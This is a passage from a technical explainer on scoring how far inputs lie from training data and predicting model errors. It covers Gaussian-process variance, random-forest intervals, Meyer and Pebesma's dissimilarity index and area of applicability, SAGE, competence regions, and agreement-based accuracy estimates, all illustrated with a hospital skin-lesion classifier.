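where K holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, k_x holds those between x and each training input, and σ² is the noise. With a single noise-free training point at distance r and the common kernel exp(−r²/2ℓ²), the variance is 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²). It is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Further away it stays close to 1, which is the variance the model had before it received any data.

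This formula does not include the training answers. Geostatisticians call the method kriging, and Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimation of local training data point densities* that the kriging variance depends on where the samples lie and on the assumed correlation between places, but not on the values observed there. Gaussian-process variance therefore measures distance from the training data in units of ℓ. The answers affect it only indirectly, because engineers usually choose ℓ to fit them.

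### Why a random forest's interval stops widening

A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each fitted to a different resample of the training data. A tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a lesion is wider than 8 millimetres, until the input reaches a leaf. The tree then predicts the average target value of the training examples in that leaf. People often use quantiles of the trees' predictions as the ends of an uncertainty interval.

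Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, compare this interval with that of a linear regression, using a single predictor. The variance behind the linear interval is

s² [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²]

where s² is the residual variance and x̄ the mean of the n training inputs. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the mean, so the interval keeps widening. The forest's interval has a constant width outside the range of the training data.

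Suppose the widest lesion in the archive measures 12 millimetres. A tree places its thresholds between training values, so no tree has a width threshold above 12. Two lesions of 13 and 60 millimetres that are otherwise identical therefore end in the same leaf of every tree. Each tree makes the same prediction for both, so the forest gives both the same interval. Quantile regression forests, which build the interval from the individual training targets in the leaves, have the same defect because the leaves are the same.

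A linear interval can also be wrong, because it widens at the correct rate only if the relation is a straight line, but it does respond to distance from the training data. The spread across a forest's trees shows how sensitive a prediction is to the choice of training examples, so an engineer has to measure an input's distance from those examples separately.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

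Chemists faced this problem before mapmakers did. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure. A model fitted to one family of compounds may fail on another, so chemists try to state the model's applicability domain, the set of molecules for which its predictions should hold. *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, cites a 2005 workshop report by Netzeva and colleagues for the term. In 2004, Sheridan and colleagues argued that a molecule's similarity to the training molecules is a good guide to the accuracy of its prediction.

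The simplest domain is a range for each predictor, but this includes combinations of values that never occurred in training. If the small molecules in a dataset are all soluble in water and the large ones all insoluble, a small insoluble molecule is within both ranges but unlike any training example. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training points, would exclude many such cases but still include any empty region in the middle of the data. Meyer and Pebesma make both objections and prefer the distance to the nearest training point, which is large in any empty region.

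The distance to the training data depends on which predictors it includes. In a study of chemical discovery, Janet and colleagues (2019) measured distance in a neural network's learned features, as the feature scores for classifiers do. This leaves out information the network doesn't use, but a random forest has no learned features to measure distance in.

### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma developed their index for environmental maps. A typical mapmaker measures something at a few hundred places, trains a model on predictors such as temperature and rainfall, and predicts a value for every pixel of a continent. One global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms, covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although its model had no training data from either.

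The calculation starts by putting all predictors on a common scale. For each predictor j, the mapmaker subtracts the training mean and divides by the training standard deviation s_j, which gives a standardised value z_j. She then multiplies z_j by a weight w_j, the predictor's importance in the model. For a random forest, Meyer and Pebesma use permutation importance: shuffle one predictor's values among the examples and record how much the mean squared error rises. The distance between two points a and b is

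d(a,b) = √( Σ_j w_j² (z_aj − z_bj)² )

and the dissimilarity index of a new point x is

DI(x) = min_i d(x,i) / d̄

where i runs over the training points and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of them. In an example from a preprint of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07.

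An index of 0 means that the new point has the same weighted predictor values as some training point. An index above 1 means that the distance from the new point to its nearest training point is greater than the average distance between two training points. That is very far, because even in scattered data most points have a neighbour much closer than the average pair, so a sensible limit is usually below 1.

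### A threshold that follows the folds

To set a limit with a definite meaning, Meyer and Pebesma define the area of applicability as the area where the model was able to learn from the data and where its cross-validation error holds on average. In cross-validation, the mapmaker divides the training data into groups called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, predicts the answers in the remaining fold, and repeats this for every fold. The resulting error comes from predictions at certain distances from the training data, so it should apply to new points at similar distances.

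The threshold comes from those distances. The mapmaker computes an index for each training point using its nearest neighbour in a different fold, because the model that predicted the point in cross-validation was not trained on the point's own fold. In the published paper's example, a training point lies 90.28 from its nearest neighbour in another fold. Dividing by the average distance of 124.1 gives an index of 0.73. A new point 114.05 from its nearest training point has an index of 0.92, which exceeds the threshold, so it is outside the area.

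The two versions of the paper choose the threshold differently. The 2020 preprint uses the 0.95 quantile of the training points' indices. The 2021 paper uses the largest index that is not an outlier, meaning one that is no more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.30, indices above 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 are outliers. Mahoney describes the later rule, as do Schumacher and colleagues, so it has replaced the quantile in practice. The quantile always leaves about 5% of the training points outside, like the usual threshold for classifiers, whereas the later rule may leave none. In the simulated map that both versions use as an example, the threshold rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

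The area depends on the folds because the threshold does. Suppose a survey takes ten soil samples in each of 50 fields. If the mapmaker assigns samples to folds at random, nearly every sample has a close neighbour from the same field in another fold, so the cross-validation error, the threshold and the area are all small. If she leaves out whole fields at a time, all three are larger. Each error figure applies only to the area computed from the same folds, so reporting the small error with the large area would mislead readers.

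In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) recommend choosing folds so that cross-validation resembles the real task. Their software searches for folds in which the distances from left-out samples to the remaining samples match the distances from the map's pixels to the samples. This is possible because a mapmaker has the predictors for every pixel before making any predictions. The hospital can't do this until it has collected photographs from the clinics.

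Different programs may also compute slightly different thresholds from the same data. CAST standardises the predictors once, using all the training points, while waywiser standardises them separately for each fold so that left-out points don't affect the scale. Mahoney reports that this makes waywiser's threshold slightly higher.

### The 972 simulations

Checking the area of applicability requires the true value of the response at every pixel, which no real survey provides, so Meyer and Pebesma simulated it. They combined six variables from a set of 19 climate variables for Europe into an artificial response, using bell-shaped curves, and varied the centres and widths of the curves to create 81 different responses. For each response they drew three random samples at each of four sizes (25, 50, 75 and 100 places), giving 972 simulations. In each simulation they trained a random forest of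 500 trees, estimated its error by cross-validation with ten random folds, and compared this estimate with the true error over 81,796 pixels.

In the preprint, the average gap between the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area was 0.002. This figure overstates the agreement, because Meyer and Pebesma tried six quantiles as thresholds and chose 0.95 for bringing the gap close to zero in these same simulations. It also averages positive and negative differences, which partly cancel out. With the new rule, the published paper again reports close agreement on average inside the area and much larger true errors outside it.

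In one simulation with 50 sampled places, the cross-validation error was 0.08 for a response that ranged from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area, 0.44 outside it and 0.10 over the whole map. These figures imply that only about 3% of the map lay outside, so a small region accounted for much of the total error. The index was highest in the Alps and on Norway's west coast, whose climates the 50 places hardly covered. Its correlation with the true absolute error across the map was 0.71. The standard deviation of the trees' predictions followed a quite different pattern that didn't match the errors.

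The index is much less useful for predicting the size of the error at a particular pixel. Meyer and Pebesma used the cross-validation results to fit a curve that converts the index into an expected error. Within the area, these expected errors explained only 21% of the variation in the true errors, on average over the simulations (R² = 0.21). Errors will probably be even harder to predict on real data, because the artificial response was a clear function of the predictors and most errors came from gaps in coverage. On a real map, many errors have causes that no predictor measures, so a pixel can be close to the training data on every predictor and still have a wrong prediction.

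Meyer and Pebesma drew the samples for all 972 simulations at random from the whole of Europe, so each pixel was equally likely to be selected. The simulations therefore test the method under the perfect-sample assumption. Clustered samples appear in only one additional example.

### One neighbour or many

The index is the same whether a new point is close to a single stray training point or to a dense group of them. Schumacher and colleagues instead propose local point density, the number of training points within the threshold distance of the new point. A count of zero means the point is outside the area of applicability.

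They tested the count on another artificial map of Europe, with 100 randomly placed samples. Inside the area, the true error averaged 0.044, close to the cross-validation error of 0.05. However, it was larger than the cross-validation error where few training points were near, and clearly smaller where there were many. A curve based on the count predicted the local error better than one based on the index, with an R² of 0.74 against 0.57. On a real map of plant species in South America, the western Amazon had low index values but also low counts, so its predictions depended on a handful of similar places.

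Neither score proves that a prediction is wrong. One training point nearby is enough if the outcome hardly changes in that region and the measurements contain little noise, while even many don't help if an important predictor is missing. Distances, like densities, also depend on how one records a measurement. Replacing rainfall by its logarithm leaves a random forest's fit unchanged, because the values keep their order, but Meyer and Pebesma warn that it can change the area of applicability considerably.

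### Clinical and survival models

Medical regressors often have dozens or thousands of predictors, most of which are irrelevant to the outcome. Many of these regressors are survival models, which predict how long a patient will live. If a patient was still alive at their last appointment, doctors know only that the survival time is longer than the time observed, so a score that doesn't require true survival times is attractive.

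Lu and Ishwaran designed a score for such models that, like the dissimilarity index, gives more weight to important predictors. They fit a random forest and use a separate procedure to select and weight the important predictors. A new patient falls into one leaf of each tree, and each leaf corresponds to a set of conditions, such as "over 60 and with a tumour under 3 centimetres". The method drops one condition at a time and counts how often each training patient satisfies the rest. Those who do so often, and about equally often whichever condition is dropped, become the new patient's neighbours. The score is the average weighted distance to at least 50 or so of these neighbours.

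In the first test, only five of ten predictors affected the outcome. Lu and Ishwaran shifted the most important predictor by between 0.05 and 2 standard deviations and counted an input as an outlier if the shift took it outside the range of possible training values. Their score detected small shifts best, but Gaussian-process variance and nearest-neighbour distance did almost as well on large ones.

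Lu and Ishwaran then created three kinds of artificial outlier in 61 regression datasets. Versions of the new score ranked highest for two kinds. The plain Mahalanobis distance ranked highest for the third, which they attribute to having used a Mahalanobis distance to decide which points counted as outliers. Such a benchmark partly measures how well a score matches the tester's definition of an outlier.

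The new score also did well on five cancer datasets with 78 to 240 patients and hundreds of gene measurements each. To include methods that can't handle survival times, Lu and Ishwaran replaced the times with another model's predicted risk. They also applied the score to 6,142 patients with oesophageal cancer and reported patterns related to the surgical removal of lymph nodes.

Lu and Ishwaran aim to detect what they call "functionally OOD" inputs, for which the relation between input and answer has changed in a region the model relies on. Their tests show that the method is good at finding unusual values of important predictors, which isn't quite the same thing. In the first simulation, only the inputs change, and the formula that links predictors to answers stays the same. As with the re-read skin tumours, a score computed from inputs alone couldn't detect a change in the relation.

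### Predictors that barely vary

Importance weights have a weakness that could not show up in these tests. A model can learn a predictor's effect only if the predictor varies in the training data. If it hardly varies there, its importance is low, and a distance weighted by importance may stay small even when the predictor later changes a lot.

Suppose the grain yield of a plot rises by 1 kilogram for every centimetre of water from rain or irrigation. In the sample, the standard deviation is 10 centimetres for rainfall but only 0.5 centimetres for irrigation, because the survey recruited its farms through one association whose members water their fields similarly. If a model learns an effect of β per unit for a predictor with standard deviation s, shuffling that predictor raises the mean squared error by 2β²s². Here β = 1, so the importance is 2 × 10² = 200 for rain and 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 for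 irrigation.

Now the model meets a farm that uses 10 centimetres more irrigation than any similar farm in the sample. Standardising makes this change look enormous, since it amounts to 20 standard deviations. But the weight reduces it to 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is the weighted distance that half a centimetre of rain would produce. In general, a change of Δ contributes

2β²s² × Δ/s = 2β²sΔ

to the distance, and this goes to zero as s does. The effect on the true yield is βΔ, which doesn't depend on s at all. Standardising and weighting pull in opposite directions, and here the weighting wins.

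| Weight in the distance | 10 cm of extra irrigation counts like |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.5 cm of rain |
| Square root of permutation importance | 10 cm of rain |
| No weights | 200 cm of rain |

The square root gives the right answer in this idealised case only because we assume the model has learned the effect of irrigation perfectly. A real forest might never split on irrigation, since noise can easily hide differences of half a centimetre. Shuffling irrigation would then change nothing, and its importance would be zero with or without the square root. The exact figures also depend on the software. In Meyer and Pebesma's example, the importances run from 1.5 to 12 although the response never exceeds 1, so they can't be raw increases in squared error, and a rescaled measure may shrink less steeply.

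The problem is worse in Lu and Ishwaran's method, which drops unselected predictors. Their benchmarks altered only the most important tenth of the predictors, so they couldn't reveal the problem. Meyer and Pebesma compared weighted and unweighted distances on their example map, where weighting raised the correlation with the true error from 0.62 to 0.71. But their samples were drawn at random from all over Europe, so a predictor that varied widely across the map was likely to vary in the sample too. This isn't true of the farm survey, where the way farms were recruited made irrigation look unimportant.

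Meyer and Pebesma mention that experts could set the weights before anyone trains a model, though they suggest this for planning where to sample. An agronomist would be unlikely to give irrigation a weight near zero. An easier safeguard is to check each predictor's range separately, alongside the weighted index. That check would flag the new farm, but also farms with unusual values of predictors that have no effect on yield.

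## Scores meant to predict error

A hospital cares about unusual photographs mainly because its model may get them wrong. A generalisation score is meant to predict those errors directly. Let f(x) be the model's answer for input x, and y the true answer. An ideal score for a classifier would equal the probability of an error,

r(x) = P(f(x) ≠ y | x)

and an ideal score for a regressor would equal the expected squared error,

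r(x) = E[(f(x) − y)² | x]

To decide which cases go to a doctor, a real score only has to rank inputs in roughly the same order as r(x), without matching these values.

A generalisation score estimates the average of r(x) over a batch of unlabelled inputs. This average is about the error rate the hospital would find if dermatologists labelled every photograph. The estimate helps the hospital decide whether to withdraw the model from a clinic, but it doesn't show which patients received a wrong answer.

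An OOD score is meant to measure how much a photograph differs from the archive, which, unlike r(x), doesn't depend on which model the hospital uses. Some formulas serve as both kinds of score, which then differ only in what they are tested against. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, tested the maximum softmax probability for finding both outliers and errors.

### Checking a monitor against errors

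A score's AUROC can depend on whether it is tested on detecting errors or outliers. In the ten-input example from the first section, the model gets all four outliers wrong because it has no correct label for them. Suppose it also calls the melanoma, which scored 35, a naevus, and gets the other five ordinary lesions right. The five errors and five correct answers form 25 pairs, and the error has the higher score in 20 of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.80 for errors, compared with 0.875 for outliers. Even a perfect OOD detector, which would flag exactly the four outliers, would not flag the misclassified melanoma.

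Guérin and colleagues argue that testers should judge every safety monitor by the model errors it catches, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. They consider OOD detection an unnecessary stand-in for this task, since anyone with labelled test data can run the model and see where it fails.

To measure how good a stand-in it is, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in a benchmark because the tester knows which collection each image came from. They paired three ordinary image collections with nine outlier sets each. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to make a network fail. With two networks, this gave 54 tests.

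In more than half of the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed over 7% of the network's errors, and every error it missed was on an ordinary image. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered and adversarial images. These percentages depend heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of ordinary images wrong, and a test contains 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from new classes, which it always gets wrong. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 images come from new classes, it catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. A clinic that rarely sees diseases outside the classifier's classes is closer to the second case, so the benchmark probably understates the share of errors the detector would miss there.

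A perfect out-of-distribution detector also rejects inputs that the network classifies correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by a factor of 3, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 55%. A detector that rejects all the brightened images therefore discards more correct answers than wrong ones.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including the maximum softmax probability, energy and the Mahalanobis distance. The ranking depended on whether the task was to catch errors or outliers. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of outliers. Clipping unusually large features before computing a score also helped more clearly with errors than with outliers. The winner of an OOD benchmark may therefore not be the best error detector. Five of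 the monitors needed a threshold, and for each one Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on the test data. A hospital couldn't do this, so its results would probably be worse.

The focus on errors also suggests fitting a monitor only on training images that the network classifies correctly. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor normally treats these as examples of safe inputs. Leaving them out takes almost no extra work. When Guérin and colleagues did so, the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its alarms were still justified.

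The ranking changes partly because errors on familiar inputs produce different signals from errors on strange ones. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that scores computed from class probabilities were best at detecting misclassified ordinary images, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive under stronger shifts. Combining two kinds of detector can therefore help. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that adding OOD scores to safety classifiers for language models raised recall on unfamiliar kinds of failure from 39% to 45%.

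For a regressor, the scope also depends on how large an error the hospital tolerates. If the hospital tolerates larger errors, the scope grows even though the model is unchanged.

### Correct answers that are luck

One objection is that a correct answer to a strange input may be luck. Suppose a clinic's camera breaks and produces almost white pictures. If the model guesses randomly among three classes, about a third of its labels will be right, and those pictures count as within the model's scope. If a monitor rejects the whole batch, each lucky guess then counts as a false alarm, although no doctor would want to rely on any of the labels.

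This objection is right about single inputs. For one photograph with a definite diagnosis, r(x) is either 0 or 1, and we cannot tell luck from skill using that value alone. The difference appears only across a group of similar inputs. The error rate is about two thirds among the white pictures, so flagging all of them is sensible, but it may be close to zero among the plain moles that are rare in the archive. Both groups are unlike the archive, but a dermatologist could find out which one the model can handle by labelling 50 pictures from each. A monitor should therefore aim to predict the error rate among inputs similar to the current one, rather than measure how unusual that input is.

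A more difficult case is an answer that is right for a reason that may not last. If doctors placed a ruler beside most of the melanomas they photographed, a model might learn to associate rulers with melanoma. It would do well at a clinic with the same habit, and so would any monitor that accepted its answers. Labelling 50 more pictures from that clinic wouldn't reveal the problem, because a check against errors is valid only for conditions like those of the test. An OOD score might not help either, since a picture with a ruler resembles the training pictures.

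### A score from a supervised autoencoder

*Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson, 2025) proposes SAGE, or "supervised autoencoder for generalizability estimation", a score for both classifiers and regressors. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input to a few numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from them. A supervised autoencoder adds a small network that predicts the true answer from the same numbers. Training reduces the rebuilding error and the prediction error together, so the compressed version has to keep information about both the input's appearance and its class.

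The autoencoder is a companion to the model in use and doesn't replace it. After training it, the engineer computes three measures for each training example and each new input:

- the logarithm of the average distance to the k nearest training examples, measured between the compressed versions, with k = 100 for images
- the reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version
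- the negative logarithm of the companion classifier's confidence, after an adjustment that brings its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy

All three are higher for less typical inputs, but they have different units. To make them comparable, the engineer converts each into an exceedance probability, the share of training examples with a value at least as extreme:

q_j(x) = (number of training examples with measure j ≥ m_j(x)) / n

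Here m_j(x) is the new input's value for measure j, and n is the number of training examples. If q_j is 0.02 for reconstruction error, only 2% of the training examples were as hard to rebuild. The score is the geometric mean of the three probabilities:

SAGE(x) = (q_1(x) × q_2(x) × q_3(x))^(1/3)

A high value means that the input is typical, which is the opposite of most scores so far. An engineer discards inputs that score below a threshold.

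The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to a single bad result. With exceedance probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01, the score is 0.13, while the ordinary average would be 0.30. If an input is more extreme than every training example on just one measure, its score is zero. This is useful because each measure can miss some unusual inputs. Blurred CIFAR-10 pictures were easier to rebuild than the originals, so reconstruction error alone would have made them look typical. But they were further from the training examples, and the classifier was less confident about them. The classifier was fully confident about pictures of random coloured noise, but the other two measures showed that they were unusual.

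Discarding scores below 0.1 would remove 10% of the training examples if the three measures always ranked examples in the same order, but only 3.2% if the measures were statistically independent. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it removed 6.3%, so the measures overlap more than Schreyer and colleagues suggest when they call them independent. The mean training score of 0.444 also suggests some overlap, since independence would give 0.42. It is therefore safer to choose the threshold by the share of development inputs it discards than to assume that a threshold of 0.1 discards 10%.

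Schreyer and colleagues also compute the exceedance probabilities from the examples used to train the autoencoder. If the autoencoder had partly memorised these examples, it would reconstruct them unusually well, and every new input would look worse by comparison. This hardly mattered for MNIST, where new test images had a mean score of 0.441, but it could matter for a small archive. The dissimilarity index avoids a similar problem by comparing each training point only with points from other folds.

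Because the measures come from the companion, SAGE works with any model, including one whose internal features are inaccessible. For the same reason, it can't reflect a weakness that only the model in use has, so two models that fail on different inputs would get identical scores. Its construction makes it closer to an OOD score, although Schreyer and colleagues judge it by whether it reduces error.

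### What the SAGE filter gained

For the MNIST test, Schreyer and colleagues altered 8,000 test images in eight ways, including flips, inverted brightness, blur, noise and elastic stretching. The altered images had a mean SAGE score of 0.075. A separate classifier, a ResNet-18, had an F1 of 0.99 on the original test images and 0.76 on the altered ones. F1, which is at most 1, combines precision (the share of images given a label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of images in a class that are given its label). After the filter discarded altered images with a SAGE score below 0.05, F1 on the rest rose to 0.90.

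On CIFAR-10, with ten kinds of alteration and a ResNet-34, average precision rose from 0.44 to 0.86 at a threshold of 0.2. Average precision summarises how often labels are right as we go from the classifier's most confident answers to its least confident.

The regression test was to predict the number of rings in an abalone's shell from eight measurements, using records of 4,177 of these shellfish. Schreyer and colleagues added noise to the measurements, inverted or dropped some, and doubled or halved them. The error of a separate random forest fell as the threshold rose, on both the altered and the original records.

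These gains mean little without the number of inputs discarded. Schreyer and colleagues give only one such share as a number, the 6.3% of MNIST training images that score below 0.1, and show the others as curves. They report that most altered MNIST images scored at or near zero, so even the threshold of 0.05 probably discarded most of them, and the F1 of 0.90 describes a minority that had changed little.

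A filter can raise accuracy while discarding most of a model's correct answers. Suppose a model classifies 760 of 1,000 altered images correctly, and a filter keeps 200 images, of which 180 are classified correctly. Accuracy rises from 76% on all the images to 90% on those kept, but the filter has removed 580 correct answers along with 220 errors. A hospital with enough dermatologists to review the rejected images might accept that for melanoma, but a company sorting post by handwritten codes probably wouldn't.

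Schreyer and colleagues found that SAGE did better than any of its three components at the same thresholds. But a threshold of 0.1 discards 10% of the MNIST training images when applied to a single component and only 6.3% when applied to SAGE. A fairer test would compare accuracy after each score had discarded the same number of altered images.

The tests leave out a group of images that matters for safety. A handwritten 5 turned upside down can look like a 2, and both the companion and the separate classifier may then treat it as an ordinary 2. Schreyer and colleagues call these images "imposters" and removed them from the main analysis, noting that SAGE can't detect them. The removal is defensible, since most people would also read the flipped digit as a 2. But an error predictor should find familiar-looking inputs that get wrong answers, and excluding them makes any score look better.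 Schreyer and colleagues saw no imposters among the altered CIFAR-10 images and expect them to be rare in complex pictures, but there is reason to doubt this because a melanoma can closely resemble a mole.

The abalone test simulates a smaller species by halving every measurement while keeping the number of rings. The altered records may look much like younger animals of the original species. Scores computed from the measurements could then fall in the typical range even though the model predicts too few rings.

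A regressor has no class confidence to use as the third measure, so Schreyer and colleagues list the predicted value in its place for the regression version. If the exceedance probability uses that value directly, a high prediction lowers the score whether or not it is correct. The same happens with the stand-in for softmax that Lu and Ishwaran tried.

All the shifts in these experiments were artificial, and the original training and test data came from the same collections. Every exceedance probability assumes that the training set is representative, but Schreyer and colleagues didn't test SAGE with a biased training sample. Computing the score at a clinic requires the encoder, the decoder and the compressed training examples, which may reveal private details about the people in the archive.

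### Competence regions

Real changes of source give a harder test than blurred or flipped copies. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers trained on several sources, or domains, and tested on a new one. For example, they trained a classifier on photographs, paintings and sketches of animals and other objects, then tested it on cartoons. Nearly every cartoon is out of distribution by the usual definition, so an OOD detector should ideally reject them all. Müller and colleagues instead want to accept the cartoons that the classifier can classify correctly.

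They turn an existing OOD score s(x) into an "incompetence score" and accept inputs up to a limit α:

competence region = { x : s(x) ≤ α }

The score is suitable if accuracy on the accepted inputs falls steadily as the limit α rises. A low limit then gives high accuracy on few inputs, and a very high limit gives the model's accuracy on the whole new domain. In the cartoon example, the classifier classified the nine lowest-scoring pictures correctly, but only two of the nine highest-scoring ones.

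In 2,592 experiments, Müller and colleagues tested nine scores with nine kinds of classifier on 32 tasks, using six image collections. They set α to accept 95% of held-out images from the training domains. The table gives median results for two of the scores, the nearest-neighbour distance between features and the maximum softmax probability. "Gain" is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with accepting every image from the new domain. "Gap" is accuracy on the accepted images minus accuracy on the training domains.

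| Collection | Neighbours: gain | Neighbours: gap | Neighbours: accepted | Softmax: gain | Softmax: gap | Softmax: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 | 0 | 66% | 7 | −4 | 84% |
| OfficeHome | 8 | −13 | 82% | 8 | −12 | 84% |
| VLCS | 2 | −9 | 87% | 2 | −10 | 93% |
| Terra Incognita | 32 | −8 | 37% | 4 | −38 | 85% |
| DomainNet | 4 | −6 | 85% | 3 | −8 | 94% |
| SVIRO | 4 | 0 | 28% | 4 | 0 | 60% |

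Accepting images by either score raised accuracy in every collection, so both scores carry information about errors in new domains. But in four of the six collections, typical accuracy on the accepted images remained well below the accuracy on the training domains. The results also varied greatly between tasks; for the nearest-neighbour score on DomainNet, 90% of the accuracy gaps lay between −50 and +7 points. So even when an input's score would be normal in the archive, the archive's accuracy may not apply to it.

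The largest gain was on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures from different sites, where the nearest-neighbour score raised accuracy by 32 points but rejected nearly two-thirds of the images. On SVIRO, it rejected far more images than the softmax score for the same median gain.

Müller and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of images accepted, which partly separates how selective a score is from how well it picks out images the classifier gets right. At the 95% threshold on Terra Incognita, ViM, a score that combines features with logits, raised accuracy by 28 points and accepted 41% of images. The maximum logit raised accuracy by 5 points and accepted 85%. When both accepted the same share, their accuracy was similar, so much of ViM's apparent advantage came from where the threshold fell.

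Feature scores had a clearer advantage when the new domain included unknown classes. As Müller and colleagues raised the share of images from these classes to 25%, ViM's gain grew faster than those of the softmax and maximum-logit scores. They also tested classifiers trained specifically to cope with new domains, but within the competence region none was consistently more accurate than a classifier trained in the standard way.

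A hospital may prefer to fix the accuracy it needs and let the number of rejections follow. For this purpose Müller and colleagues estimate the chance of an error at each value of the score, using labelled images from the training domains:

e(s) = P(f(x) ≠ y | s(x) = s)

If the classifier's accuracy on those domains is 94%, the method accepts only inputs with e(s) at or below 6%. Accuracy on accepted inputs from the training domains should then be at least 94%. The method also reached the target accuracy in most new domains when it used ViM, but it often accepted few images. It accepted more images when it used the maximum logit, but often missed the target accuracy.

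No threshold can guarantee the target in a new domain, because the error rate at a given score may change. Many different inputs share the same score. In the archive, a score of 40 might belong mostly to large keratoses that the model labels correctly, while in a clinic it might belong mostly to early melanomas that it gets wrong. The archive's error rate at that score, e(40), would then underestimate the error rate in the clinic, even if each lesion were equally easy to diagnose in both places.

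### Estimating the error rate of a batch

If a hospital only needs to know whether a model still works at a clinic, it can pool the scores. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Generalization Error Prediction Scoring Functions*, compared three scores for this purpose, using the same simple procedure for each. An engineer takes labelled validation data and finds a threshold τ such that the share of inputs scoring above τ equals the classifier's accuracy. The estimated accuracy on a new batch of n inputs is the share above the same threshold:

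estimated accuracy = (number of inputs with S(x) > τ) / n

If the classifier is right on 90% of the validation images, the engineer sets the threshold τ so that 90% of them score above it. If only 78% of the clinic's photographs score above τ, the classifier's estimated accuracy on those photographs is 78%.

Here S(x) is higher when an answer seems more reliable. Trivedi and colleagues tried three such scores. Confidence is the maximum softmax probability. Smoothness is the share of ten randomly altered copies of an image that get the same label as the original. Agreement is the share of other, separately trained networks that give the same label as the network being judged.

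The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and their accuracy was estimated on three kinds of new data: CIFAR-10.1, a similar test set; STL-10, which is less similar; and corrupted images. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Score | CIFAR-10.1 | STL-10 | Most severe corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1.2 | 14.9 | 6.6 |
| Smoothness | 9.6 | 34.4 | 27.4 |
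| Agreement | 0.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Agreement gave the best estimates throughout. The true accuracy reported with it was also higher, at 94% on CIFAR-10 against 90% for the other scores, so the comparison isn't quite like for like, but the difference seems too small to explain the results on STL-10. Most of the benefit came from the first four networks, and adding more mainly made the estimates less variable.

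Agreement works only if the networks make different mistakes. To make them differ more, Trivedi and colleagues gave each network wrong labels for 2% of its training images. The average error on STL-10 fell from 4.2 to 1.2 points, but on CIFAR-10.1 it rose from 0.5 to 1.8.

Removing 20% of the cars and birds from the training data, a mild form of selection on the true answer, raised the error of the agreement estimate only slightly. The error rose from 4.2 to 4.5 points on STL-10 and from 0.5 to 1.3 on CIFAR-10.1. Every class was still well represented, so this is weak evidence about an archive that contains almost no plain moles.

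An error estimate for a batch can be accurate even when the scores for its members are not. If a score overestimates the error on moles and underestimates it on melanomas, the mistakes can cancel in the average while the dangerous errors go unnoticed. Similarly, for a regressor, a mapmaker could average the expected errors that Meyer and Pebesma derive from the dissimilarity index, and the result might be close to the true average even though the index predicts the error at a single pixel poorly.

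Estimates for a batch also fail when correct answers depend on a cue that later disappears, like the ruler beside the melanoma. Trivedi and colleagues built such a case by joining each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit that matched its class, so a network could find the label from the digit alone. They then tested the network on pictures from a different collection, STL-10. When the digits still matched the classes, all three scores estimated accuracy to within 0.3 points.

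With the digits assigned at random instead, the estimates were wrong by 79 points for confidence, 87 for smoothness and 85 for agreement. An overestimate of 85 points is possible only if true accuracy is 15% or less, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When the digit matched the class in only 95% of the training images, the confidence estimate was wrong by 3.5 points and the agreement estimate by 12.6. Agreement did not help here because all the networks had learned from the same digits, so they agreed on the same wrong labels.

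## The assumption that development data are a perfect sample

Engineers fit a score to development data, set its threshold on development data and test it on a part of the same data. When a hospital then lets the score decide which photographs a dermatologist should check, it relies on an argument that people seldom write out:

1. The development data are independent random draws from the production population.
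2. The score ranks inputs by how rare they are in the development data.
3. An input that is rare in the development data is also rare in production.
4. The model tends to get rare inputs wrong.

If all four premises hold, a photograph above the threshold is one of the few unusual cases the clinics will see, and the model will probably mislabel it, so a dermatologist should look at it.

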